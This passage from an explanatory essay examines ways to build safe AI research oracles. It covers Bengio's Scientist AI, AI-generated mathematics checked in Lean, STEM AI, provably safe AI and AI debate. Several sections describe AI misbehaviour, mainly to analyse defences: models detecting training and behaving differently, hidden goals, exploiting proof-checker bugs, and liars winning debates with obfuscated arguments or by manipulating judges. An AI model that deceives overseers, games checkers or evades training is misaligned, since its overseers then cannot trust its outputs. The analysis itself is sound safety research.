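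This reply works better for scattered faults than for an optimiser, which could produce 10,000 coordinated errors with a single mechanism. Those errors might also add little to the loss. If one training question in 100 concerns safety, and the optimiser answers one in 1,000 of those falsely, it gives a false answer to only one training question in 100,000. The paper requires training to give safety questions a minimum weight, which would increase the loss from such errors, but it doesn't specify how large the weight must be.

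The paper suggests a useful test in which researchers compare networks with similar losses and check whether information available to the training algorithm, such as the size of its adjustments, predicts which networks behave dangerously on a stand-in task. If it does, training might be able to select the dangerous networks by accident, and *C*<sub>bad</sub> could be large.

### Harms the theorem does not cover

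LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions and addresses only the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals. The case does not cover deliberate misuse of an honest predictor. To limit misuse, Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access and let the public ask only factual questions that don't concern the behaviour of agents. This would stop someone from asking what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug, but it might also stop a health ministry from asking how patients would respond to a new treatment.

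The theorem also doesn't cover honest errors. It measures danger by the posterior, or what an ideal reasoner could foresee from the available data. If a drug causes harm after fifteen years and the data contain no sign of this, a predictor that rates the drug as safe isn't dangerous in the theorem's sense. The institute would still need long trials to detect such harm.

Individually harmless answers can also add up to a serious risk. Suppose each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of some disaster by 0.01, well below the guardrail's threshold of 0.1. If the effects accumulate, the total increase is 10, which turns a one-in-a-million chance into about 2%. The safety argument therefore needs the further assumption that even the ideal posterior would stay within the limit over the whole period of use. According to the paper, designers must check or assume this for each harm.

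The theorem also covers only a single predictor, not several that interact or an agent that developers build on top of one. *AI Safety* recommends adding other controls that are at least partly independent of the predictor, so that one mistaken estimate isn't enough to cause harm.

### Whether the predictor reports what it represents

A model may represent the truth internally but report something else. Researchers call the problem of getting it to report the truth "eliciting latent knowledge". The problem is hard because developers can't reward true answers to questions whose answers they don't know. A model that has learned from people's statements may also report what a person would say.

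Scientist AI's factual format is meant to solve much of this problem. The institute asks whether K works, rather than what an oncologist would say about K. The explainer's hidden causes are sentences in ordinary language, so people can ask about them directly. Their probabilities feed into the final answer, and an explanation that didn't support that answer would make the predictor less consistent and raise its loss. The network might still hold beliefs that it cannot put into words. Bengio accepts this in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* but argues that the system might withhold knowledge without lying.

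That conclusion depends on what the predictor learns the factual format to mean. Every factual record in the training data was accepted as verified by some person or program. The predictor could therefore learn that the format means "this is true" or "a competent checker would accept this", since both fit the records. The two meanings differ only when competent checkers are wrong, which is when the institute most needs a system better than its own scientists.

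Bengio and his colleagues expect the predictor to learn the true meaning because it explains the data more simply. One fact about K can account for measurements, papers and arguments in many languages, while a distorted meaning would need extra complexity to fit them all. This is a persuasive argument against eccentric meanings, but "what a checker would accept" is not very complicated. The researchers propose testing whether the predictor gives consistent answers to paraphrases, translations and contradictory statements, but a predictor that consistently reported what experts would accept could pass.

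Most verified facts come from mathematics, computing and the natural sciences, so the format also has to generalize to subjects such as psychology, where nearly all the data are claims. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that if it generalized badly, the predictor would give uncertain answers, with probabilities far from 0 and 1. That failure would be safe, though the paper treats the underlying claim about language as an assumption to test.

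Nobody has yet published the software that would sort the records, and the paper only lists what contextualisation must achieve. The hospital's survival times are an example of data that is hard to sort. Filing them as facts would let a dishonest hospital put false facts into the training data, but filing them as claims would leave medicine with hardly any facts. Bengio suggests a separate format for scientific observations and expects a small proportion of errors to make little difference.

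For an early version, he agreed with his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that existing language models could label the sources and pick out the verified facts, with some human oversight. Scientist AI would then depend on the kind of model whose hidden goals it was designed to avoid. The safety argument assumes that nobody has selected the data to steer the predictor, but a misaligned labelling model might do so.

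### Competing with agents, and becoming one

Even if Scientist AI works, people may prefer agents because they are faster and finish the job. A forum post, *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, argues that the 2025 version would also be worse at science, because data alone often can't show whether one thing causes another and a scientist has to intervene and see what changes. A commenter replied that a model can learn a lot about causes by assuming, for example, that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly.

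Bengio answers that the predictor can learn from experiments that others have run, and can estimate how much a new one would reveal. For drug K, it could calculate that a trial on patients with the mutation would reveal more than another trial on everyone. The institute could run the trial and add the results to the data, so Scientist AI can benefit from experiments without choosing them by itself.

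The post also repeats the objection to tool AI that the best plan for curing cancer might include building an agent. The guardrail would block such a plan only if the predictor identified the danger and the designers had listed it as a harm.

In the interview, recorded in April 2026, Bengio went further and proposed turning Scientist AI itself into an agent. Once the predictor is honest, the scaffold can use it to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal without causing harm, and choose the best. But a search for good actions can also find harmful ones that the guardrail mistakenly approves. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000, a system that happens to propose 100 harmful plans has about a 1% chance of getting one through, while a search through 100,000 harmful plans would find about ten that the guardrail approves.

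Bengio's solution is to train one network both to choose actions and to estimate their harm. The network would also estimate how reliable its own answers are, and training would keep it from favouring actions whose harm it couldn't judge reliably. He said the mathematics behind the predictor extends to this agent, but the paper released in July covers only the predictor, and LawZero describes agents as current research. The agent would also lack one of the main attractions of a research oracle, which is that nothing happens until a person decides to act on an answer.

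Bengio expects Scientist AI to cost about as much to train as an ordinary model of the same size, since it can use the same kind of network and the same raw data. He also thinks its more structured reasoning could make it more capable. Training one from scratch to match the leading models would cost billions of dollars. According to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), LawZero has received CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, an amount Bengio considers enough for a proof of concept. Wiblin reports that critics worry AI is advancing so quickly that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter.

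Continuing to train an existing model with Scientist AI's data and objective costs less than training one from scratch, but it loses the mathematical guarantee, which requires starting from a random network. LawZero plans to try this and measure whether deception falls as the extra training increases. It also plans to train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data.

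Bengio said that in early work on Scientist AI, most of the openly available models his team tried did worse on standard tests after a little extra training on anything, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those tests. A drop in scores would therefore not show that Scientist AI's training had made a model less capable.

The experiment listed on LawZero's research page tested existing language models. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence, then asked it which sentence that was. The models could identify the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one of which developers use during training. A model might therefore be able to detect that it is being trained and behave differently. This result supports Bengio's case for not relying on good behaviour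 during training, but the experiment didn't test whether his own predictor would be honest.

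## Mathematical answers that a computer can check

Mathematicians can use an AI's proof without deciding whether the AI is honest, because a small computer program can check every step. This makes the mathematics of 2026 the closest thing yet to a working research oracle. People gave AI models problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, and the models returned proofs, which had no effect until somebody used them.

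djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. One might suspect that AI mostly finds counterexamples, since a fast search can try many candidates. But among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

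### How a proof checker works

In a formal proof, every step follows from the foundations of mathematics by fixed rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that these proofs usually have far too many steps to check by hand, so mathematicians use software to check them. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs.

Suppose an AI is asked to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. Stated formally, if *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n* for whole numbers *m* and *n*, then *a* + *b* = 2*k* for some whole number *k*. The proof has to give *k* and justify the equation. If the AI gives *k* = *m* + *n* and cites the rule that 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*), the checker confirms that the rule applies and accepts the proof. The checker would reject a proof that gives *k* = *mn*, because no rule justifies the equation, even if the AI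 explains it persuasively.

A small program called the kernel does this checking. Lean includes a lot of other software for finding and writing proofs, but the kernel checks whatever that software produces. A reader who trusts the kernel and understands the statement, including its definitions, therefore doesn't have to trust the author or read the proof.

Kernels can have bugs, and one bug can be enough to let an author prove any statement, because any statement follows from a proof that 0 = 1. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that past bugs in Lean allowed this, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining weaknesses. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs this year, though he has not seen an AI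 agent try to exploit one unless somebody asked it to.

The usual precaution is to export the proof as plain data and run it through several checkers written by different programmers, who are unlikely to have made the same mistake. There are now 36 such checkers. Breitner, who works on Lean, created one called con-leche that comes with a formal proof of its own reliability. That proof assumes standard set theory, which people still have to trust, but mathematicians have relied on it for about a century.

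### Five results and how people checked them

In two of the best-known cases, AI agents translated an existing human proof into a form that a computer can check. Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor proved in the 1990s, states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is greater than 2. In September, Anthropic published the first complete formal version. Dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). Anthropic used a 1995 account of the original argument, according to *FLT* (2026), a post on the blog Xena by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. Buzzard had been formalising a more modern proof.

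The other translation covered the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, so few people could ever have checked it all. Axiom Math reported in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that dozens of agents directed by its staff produced a formal version in 24 days. They found errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments.

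The other three results were new. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about the limits of fast approximation. For example, someone may want to divide a social network into two groups with as many friendships as possible between them. Finding the best division of a large network seems to take impossibly long, but a standard fast method guarantees about 87.8% of the best result. The proof implies that guaranteeing anything better is as hard as solving thousands of other problems for which nobody has a fast method. OpenAI published a Lean proof with the paper.

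On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude models. The hypothesis implies that primes are spread about as evenly as they would be if each whole number *x* had an independent 1/ln(*x*) chance of being prime. That rule predicts about 78,627 primes below a million, and the actual number is 78,498. Alpöge's proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, which is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

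Volunteers checked the proof in about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the volunteers started from a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted for Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement, and several checkers, including con-leche, accepted it. The checkers worked only on the exported data, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have affected them.

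The fifth result settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. Anthropic released a short paper by Claude on December 2, with 3,753 lines of Lean. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes how independent auditors rebuilt the proof from its source files and ran it through three checkers. They also tested whether one checker would reject a deliberately incomplete version.

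OpenAI's October papers had much more uneven support. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. The three withdrawn proofs had not been formalized in Lean and were invalid because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). As of late November, Aaronson knew of no case in which an AI result with a Lean proof had to be retracted.

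### What happens if somebody leaves out a word

A checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to make sure the statement is the one they meant. The invariant subspace problem is a good example. It concerns operators, which are rules that move the points of a space while keeping straight lines straight and the origin fixed. A subspace is a flat slice through the origin, and it is invariant if the operator keeps every point of the slice within the slice. When a globe spins, for instance, its axis is an invariant line and the plane of its equator is an invariant plane.

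The problem is whether every bounded operator on a certain infinite-dimensional space has a nontrivial closed invariant subspace. A subspace is nontrivial if it is neither the whole space nor just the origin, and closed if it includes every point that its own points approach. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace.

If whoever wrote the Lean statement had left out "nontrivial", the zero subspace would answer the question, because every operator maps zero to itself. An AI could prove this in a line or two, and the checker would correctly accept the proof, but the theorem would be worthless. Anyone told only that an AI had solved the problem and Lean had checked the proof would also get the wrong answer, because the answer to the misstated question is yes.

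Leaving out "closed" is harder to notice. Starting from any point except the origin, one can apply the operator repeatedly and collect all finite combinations of the resulting points. This collection is invariant and too small to fill the space, so the answer again becomes yes. The auditors at Go Check Yourself deleted "closed" from the formal statement and confirmed that Claude's proof then failed, as it should.

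Mismatches are common in practice. Buzzard counted 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code and found that in about 38 of them, or 13%, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, quotes Buzzard's example of a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, whose Lean code proved only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who assumed that Lean code always proved a paper's main theorem would have been wrong.

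This is easiest to prevent for famous problems, because experts have had years to agree on the wording. The formal statement of one of OpenAI's October results, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, is only nine lines long and uses a definition already in Mathlib. But even old problems can be ambiguous. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that Thomas Bloom had to decide which version of some problems left by Paul Erdős was the sensible one.

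The risk is greater when an AI invents a new theory, because it then writes the definitions too, and people would have to study those definitions to know what the theorem meant. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large effort to put mathematics into formal language but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. If an AI quickly wrote thousands of definitions and nobody read them carefully, later theorems could pass every checker and still be about the wrong things.

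### Whether mathematicians understand the proofs

People can now accept a proof without understanding it. The day after the October release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, but she found the paper on it impossible to read without help from an AI, which had to combine claims scattered throughout the paper. She called its central construction "alien craziness". theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a passage in which a colleague of Melissa Lee at Monash University said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown another of the papers "straight into the bin".

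The Riemann proof is much harder to read because Alpöge released no paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At 20 pages a day, one person would need 34 years to read them. A hundred mathematicians could divide up the pages and finish in about four months, but each would have read only about 1% of the proof. Aaronson expects mathematicians to take years to work out the proof's ideas in a form they can explain.

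Proofs aren't always long, though. The invariant subspace proof is short enough that the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step explanation within days. Some of the October proofs also use familiar ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two problems that had seemed unrelated.

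None of this affects whether a theorem is true, but it greatly affects what people can do next. Number theorists had already proved many results on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis was true, and the Lean proof lets them drop that assumption. They also hoped that a proof would bring ideas they could use elsewhere, but learning that a proof has passed a checker doesn't give them any. In an update to his October post, Aaronson argued that people who understood the new ideas would eventually find practical uses for some of them. If people left that to AI models as well, they would lose much of their ability to choose good questions.

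### Who chooses the problems

People had posed the famous problems long before, some in the nineteenth century, and the companies chose which ones to try. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. Each solution took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes consulting an independent group of mathematicians about how to publish the results. The Association for Human Mathematics complained that mathematicians hadn't asked for the work. Aaronson compared the complaint to G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught Ramanujan who had told him to prove all those identities.

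The companies' choices also affect what people work on. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed out a result of their own after hearing rumours of the AI proof. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) recounts that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of the same famous conjecture on November 23. The conjecture says that computing a quantity called the permanent takes far more arithmetic than computing the similar-looking determinant. This overlap suggests that prestige has a lot to do with which problems the companies attempt.

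A model may also answer a different question from the one it was given. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described how an employee asked Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the known minimum proportion of the relevant numbers that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. The change of question was welcome in this case, and harmless because the subject was mathematics.

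People have so far kept control over which questions to ask partly because they already had a large stock of them. If problems in djbinder's top 100 continued to be solved at the recent rate, the remaining 68 would last about 13 months, though they may be harder. After that, somebody would have to decide which new problems are worth solving, and a proof checker can't determine whether a theorem is interesting.

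### An AI that knows science but not people

Limiting what the AI knows is a more ambitious approach than the 2012 advice to ask an oracle checkable questions. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger described "STEM AI", a system trained only on science, technology, engineering and mathematics, with as little information about people as possible. An AI with no model of people would struggle to deceive or manipulate them, even if it had goals they didn't share.

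Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant gave a further reason in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). People's judgment is a more independent check on an AI's work if the AI knows nothing about them. An AI that can predict how they will evaluate its work may have designed it to win their approval, which makes that approval weaker evidence that the work is good. In the cancer institute, a chemist's approval of a compound would count for more if the system that proposed it could not have known what chemists find convincing.

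It is hard to keep information about people out of the training data. Scientific papers reveal what their authors believed and what persuaded their reviewers, and even a table of drug trials reflects which diseases people chose to fund research on. A purely mathematical system is more feasible, since developers could train it without human judgments by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts. But Claude and the other models behind the 2026 results are general models trained on huge amounts of human writing, so their success doesn't show that a STEM AI could match them.

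Such a system would also be worse at explaining its work, because a good explanation depends on knowing what the reader will find difficult. Mathematicians already struggle to understand papers by models that know a great deal about people. The institute could ask a STEM AI which compound binds to a protein, but not whether patients would keep taking a drug that makes them sick. Technical knowledge can also be dangerous even if the AI doesn't manipulate anyone. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that AI models had found mathematical weaknesses in internet cryptography.

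### Proving that an AI's actions are safe

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio, proposed another extension in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They would require an AI system to come with a proof, or at least a quantified guarantee, that it is safe. Producing either requires a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a precise definition of safe behaviour, and a verifier that checks whether the AI's behaviour meets that definition within the model.

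Suppose the AI controls an insulin pump for a patient whose blood sugar is 10 units and must not fall below 4. In the world model, each dose lowers it by at most 3. The verifier can prove that two doses are safe, because 10 − 2 × 3 = 4, and that three might not be. But the world model leaves out exercise. If the patient goes running and each dose lowers blood sugar by 4, two doses bring it down to 2, which is dangerously low, even though the proof contains no mistake.

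Andrew Dickson made this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Proofs are about symbols, and people can't currently describe bodies or societies precisely enough for a proof about them to guarantee much. Supporters can partly answer him by using cautious models. If the model allows each dose to lower blood sugar by anything up to 5, the verifier permits only one dose, and the runner is safe. The system can also watch for readings that the model rules out and switch to a simple backup if one appears. But if the model allows for every possibility, the verifier will permit almost no actions, and a pump that never gives insulin would also kill the patient.

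After the mathematical advances of 2026, the difficulty of writing the proof is a much weaker objection to this approach than it was in 2024. Specialists used to need years to write proofs about complicated software, but AI can now write millions of lines of formal proof. The other two parts remain difficult. The definition of safety can go wrong in the same way as a mathematical statement with a missing word. For example, a definition that requires only that blood sugar never fall below 4 would allow it to rise to 30.

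The approach works best for systems that people designed and can describe exactly. For example, an AI could write a program for the institute's drug database and prove that the program never shows one patient's records to another. But proving that a new drug would not harm anyone would require a model of human biology that nobody has.

### Why experiments and forecasts have no such checker

A formal proof contains everything needed to check it, but a report of an experiment describes something that happened elsewhere. If an oracle reports that a compound shrank tumours in 40 of 50 mice, a program can confirm that this is 80%, but not that anyone gave the mice the compound. To check that, another laboratory has to repeat the experiment, which takes about as long as it did the first time. If it gets 31 out of 50, scientists still have to decide whether the difference came from chance, the mice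 or a false report.

Forecasts are even harder to check, because the evidence doesn't exist yet when people need the answer. A program can score a five-year survival forecast only after five years, and one correct forecast is weak evidence that the next will be right.

An oracle could still use formal proof in an empirical subject by proving that its conclusion follows from a list of assumptions. People would then need to check the assumptions but not the reasoning. If a proof that a drug will work depends on 12 independent assumptions, each with a 95% chance of being true, there is only a 54% chance that all of them are true. If any are false, the drug might still work, but the proof would no longer be a reason to expect it to.

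## Debate between AIs for answers people cannot check

No proof checker can confirm an oracle's answer about a drug, but people might be able to judge an argument about it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AIs argue over a question in front of a human judge who knows less than either of them. The proposal assumes that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, honesty is an AI's best strategy for winning, whatever its other aims. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, a group of methods for weaker judges to supervise more capable systems.

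Each AI first states an answer, and their answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge chooses the AI that gave the most true and useful information. Developers reward the winner and penalise the loser, so neither gains by helping the other to deceive. They can train a model by having it debate copies of itself, much as AlphaGo improved by playing against itself. After training, users can skip the debate and take the model's opening answer, because it should have learned to open with answers it can defend.

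### Narrowing a dispute to one patient

Suppose the cancer institute asks whether a new drug helps patients survive for a year. One debater, Alice, says it does, because 640 of the 1,024 trial patients who took it were alive after a year, compared with 600 of the 1,024 who took a placebo. The other debater, Bob, replies that only 600 of the patients who took the drug were alive. The judge does not have time to read those patients' 1,024 medical files to find out who is right.

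Alice therefore has to split her figure. She says 320 of the survivors are among patients 1 to 512 and 320 are among patients 513 to 1,024. The judge checks that these add up to 640, and Bob says the second figure is false. Alice splits that figure into 160 and 160, and Bob again says which half is false. After ten rounds, they are arguing only about patient 777. Alice says this patient survived the year. The judge opens the file, finds a death recorded in the seventh month, and rules for Bob.

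Lying more cleverly would not have helped Alice. Her figures have to add up, so if her total is false, at least one of the two halves she gives in each round must also be false. If her total had been right, Bob could only have challenged true figures, and the last file would have matched her figure. She therefore does best by giving the correct total at the start. To settle the dispute, the judge had to check only ten additions and one file.

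Debates can be this short because they follow a single line of argument. A debater who abandons a point loses, so Alice cannot answer the challenge by switching to a different trial. This would be a bad rule for human scientists, who learn from each other as they argue, but Irving and colleagues assume that fully trained debaters open with their best case.

The method also needs evidence that neither side can fake. Irving and colleagues point out that debating how a coin landed is useless if the judge never sees the coin. If the hospital had falsified patient 777's file, the debate would have settled what the file says but not whether the patient died. Many scientific questions are also harder to split into parts than a count is. Whether the trial's patients resemble those whom doctors will treat depends on many pieces of evidence that can't simply be added up. A debater could summarise all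 the evidence and let the opponent attack any part of the summary, but Irving and colleagues were unsure that this would give the right result in general.

Debate offers some protection against manipulation of the judge by an AI, the main weakness of the 2012 plan for a confined oracle. If each statement is short, manipulating the judge probably takes several statements, and the opponent can win by pointing out the manipulation.

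In the first experiment, the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from six pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing pixels to reveal, the honest one won 88.9% of the games. The honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to name a digit in advance. The debaters could not lie about the pixels themselves, so the test left out most of what makes real arguments hard to judge.

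### What a limited judge could decide in theory

Irving and colleagues also proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any question in the class PSPACE. Polynomial time means that the judge's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If it grows with the square, for example, a question twice as long takes four times the work. PSPACE contains every yes-or-no question that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the calculation takes.

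To see where the extra power comes from, consider a judge who wants the cheapest delivery route through 100 cities. She can't find it herself. If Alice shows her a route, she can add up its cost but can't tell whether a cheaper one exists. If Bob may reply, he can show her a cheaper route whenever there is one, so Alice wins only by starting with the cheapest. Further rounds let the judge settle harder questions, such as which player would win a long board game. In symbols, Alice can win a debate about question *q* if

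∃*x*<sub>0</sub> ∀*x*<sub>1</sub> ∃*x*<sub>2</sub> … *H*(*q*, *x*<sub>0</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, …) = 1

This means she has an opening statement *x*<sub>0</sub> such that, for every reply *x*<sub>1</sub>, she has a further statement *x*<sub>2</sub>, and so on, until the judge declares her the winner under rule *H*. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas of this kind can express every problem in PSPACE.

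The judge may need to read very little of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a calculation with about a million elementary steps. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step, and the other, Bob, points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads 20 binary digits to learn which step he means, then three more to check its two inputs and its result. For a calculation with *s* steps, she reads at most log<sub>2</sub>(*s*) + 3 binary digits.

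These theorems assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and always find the best statement. They also assume that the judge applies her rule without error, that the question has a definite answer her rule can identify, and that both sides see the same evidence. To use the theorems in practice, developers would need training that produces perfect play or comes close enough. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and didn't expect real models to achieve it fully.

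The assumption of unlimited computing power especially favors the honest side. In the patient example, Bob had to know which half of the figures was false. For some questions, finding out would take him an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates that an honest debater can win with a polynomial number of steps, even against a liar who uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check, instead of expanding only the part in dispute. For a research oracle, that could mean documenting every step of years of work.

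### A flaw that neither side can find

A liar can also win by making a false case too complicated to refute. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes small experiments from 2020 in which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano had people debate tricky physics questions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that the dishonest side learned to build long, complicated chains of argument that the honest side could not rebut briefly. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

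For example, suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that it is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Alice divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which one. If he picks a range with no factor, he has challenged a true claim and will lose. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, so even full access to her thoughts would not help him.

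A research oracle could do the same with a case for a drug's safety that rests on thousands of claims about human biology. An opponent might have good statistical evidence that the drug is dangerous and still be unable to identify the false claim. If the judge rewarded Alice whenever Bob failed to find a false claim, training would teach the model to build such cases.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the game so that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice still divides her case into smaller claims, but Bob now gives each one a probability of being true. Alice must pick a claim and say whether his probability is too high or too low. They debate that claim in the same way, continuing until they reach one that a person can judge. If Alice named the right direction, she earns more the further off Bob's probability is.

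If Bob believes that one of ten claims is false but doesn't know which, he gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know either, so she will probably pick a true claim, for which Bob's estimate is off by only a tenth. If she hides the flaw among ten more claims in the next round, his error shrinks to about a hundredth. She earns almost nothing, and Bob can keep his low estimate for her case as a whole. According to the theorem, Bob can always use computing power comparable to Alice's to find probabilities that she can't exploit on average.

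An honest Alice can win only if she can correctly answer every smaller claim that might come up and the person at the end judges correctly. The number of claims at each step also has to be small, because the amount of computing Bob needs contains a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup> for *q* claims, which is 4,096 for four claims and about a billion for ten.

Her argument must also be stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each part has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong, where *ρ* measures how fragile the argument is. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works. Overturning that majority would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, which gives *ρ* = 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that errors overturn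 the majority is at most 4%. An argument that fails if any one of twelve assumptions is false has *ρ* = 12.

Fragile arguments also weaken the training signal. An honest Alice's guaranteed average reward is 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup>, where *d* is the number of levels in the debate. With five levels, that is about 1 in 4,000 for the review of drug studies and 1 in 3 million for the twelve assumptions. If the only good argument for a true claim is too fragile, the debate rejects the claim along with the false ones. For most research questions, rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, though rejecting an effective drug can harm patients who need it. Mathematical proofs are often fragile, but a proof checker can verify many of them.

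Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected their main theorem in July 2026, after three of them found an error in how an earlier version defined stability. The corrected theorem lets developers use Alice's average reward to tell whether the training has worked. But it limits errors only on average, to a small share of all questions, so the few wrong answers could still be the ones that matter most, as with the institute's random checks.

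### How well debate works with real judges

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had judges choose between two answers to questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters argued for three rounds and could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine.

| Judges | No help | One AI arguing for one answer | Two AIs debating |
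|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

When one AI argued alone, for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, making it more persuasive lowered the judges' accuracy, but when two AIs debated, making both more persuasive raised it. Irving and colleagues had hoped for this result, since it means that persuasiveness helped the honest side more.

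But the judges in this experiment could have understood the text if they had been allowed to read it, and a genuine quotation often settled the question. A research oracle's users would usually have the data but be unable to follow the reasoning. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker models judging stronger ones. When the judges could already see all the information, debate did not consistently beat letting them answer alone.

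The largest recent test with people came closer to the oracle's situation. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the judges began with a false belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, with no hidden text and no more than 100 words per turn. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while listening to a single AI didn't help.

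That is a real improvement, but random guessing would have scored 50%. Combining several judges' answers by weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among judges was less reliable. In panels of similar AI judges, those in the minority were persuaded to abandon a right answer more often than a wrong one. The opposite happened in diverse panels. The supermajority vote in the 2012 plan also depended on members thinking independently.

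AI judges gained less from debate than people did. When assigned no starting belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a partial explanation. In its experiments, one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In three of five combinations of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, it made no difference.

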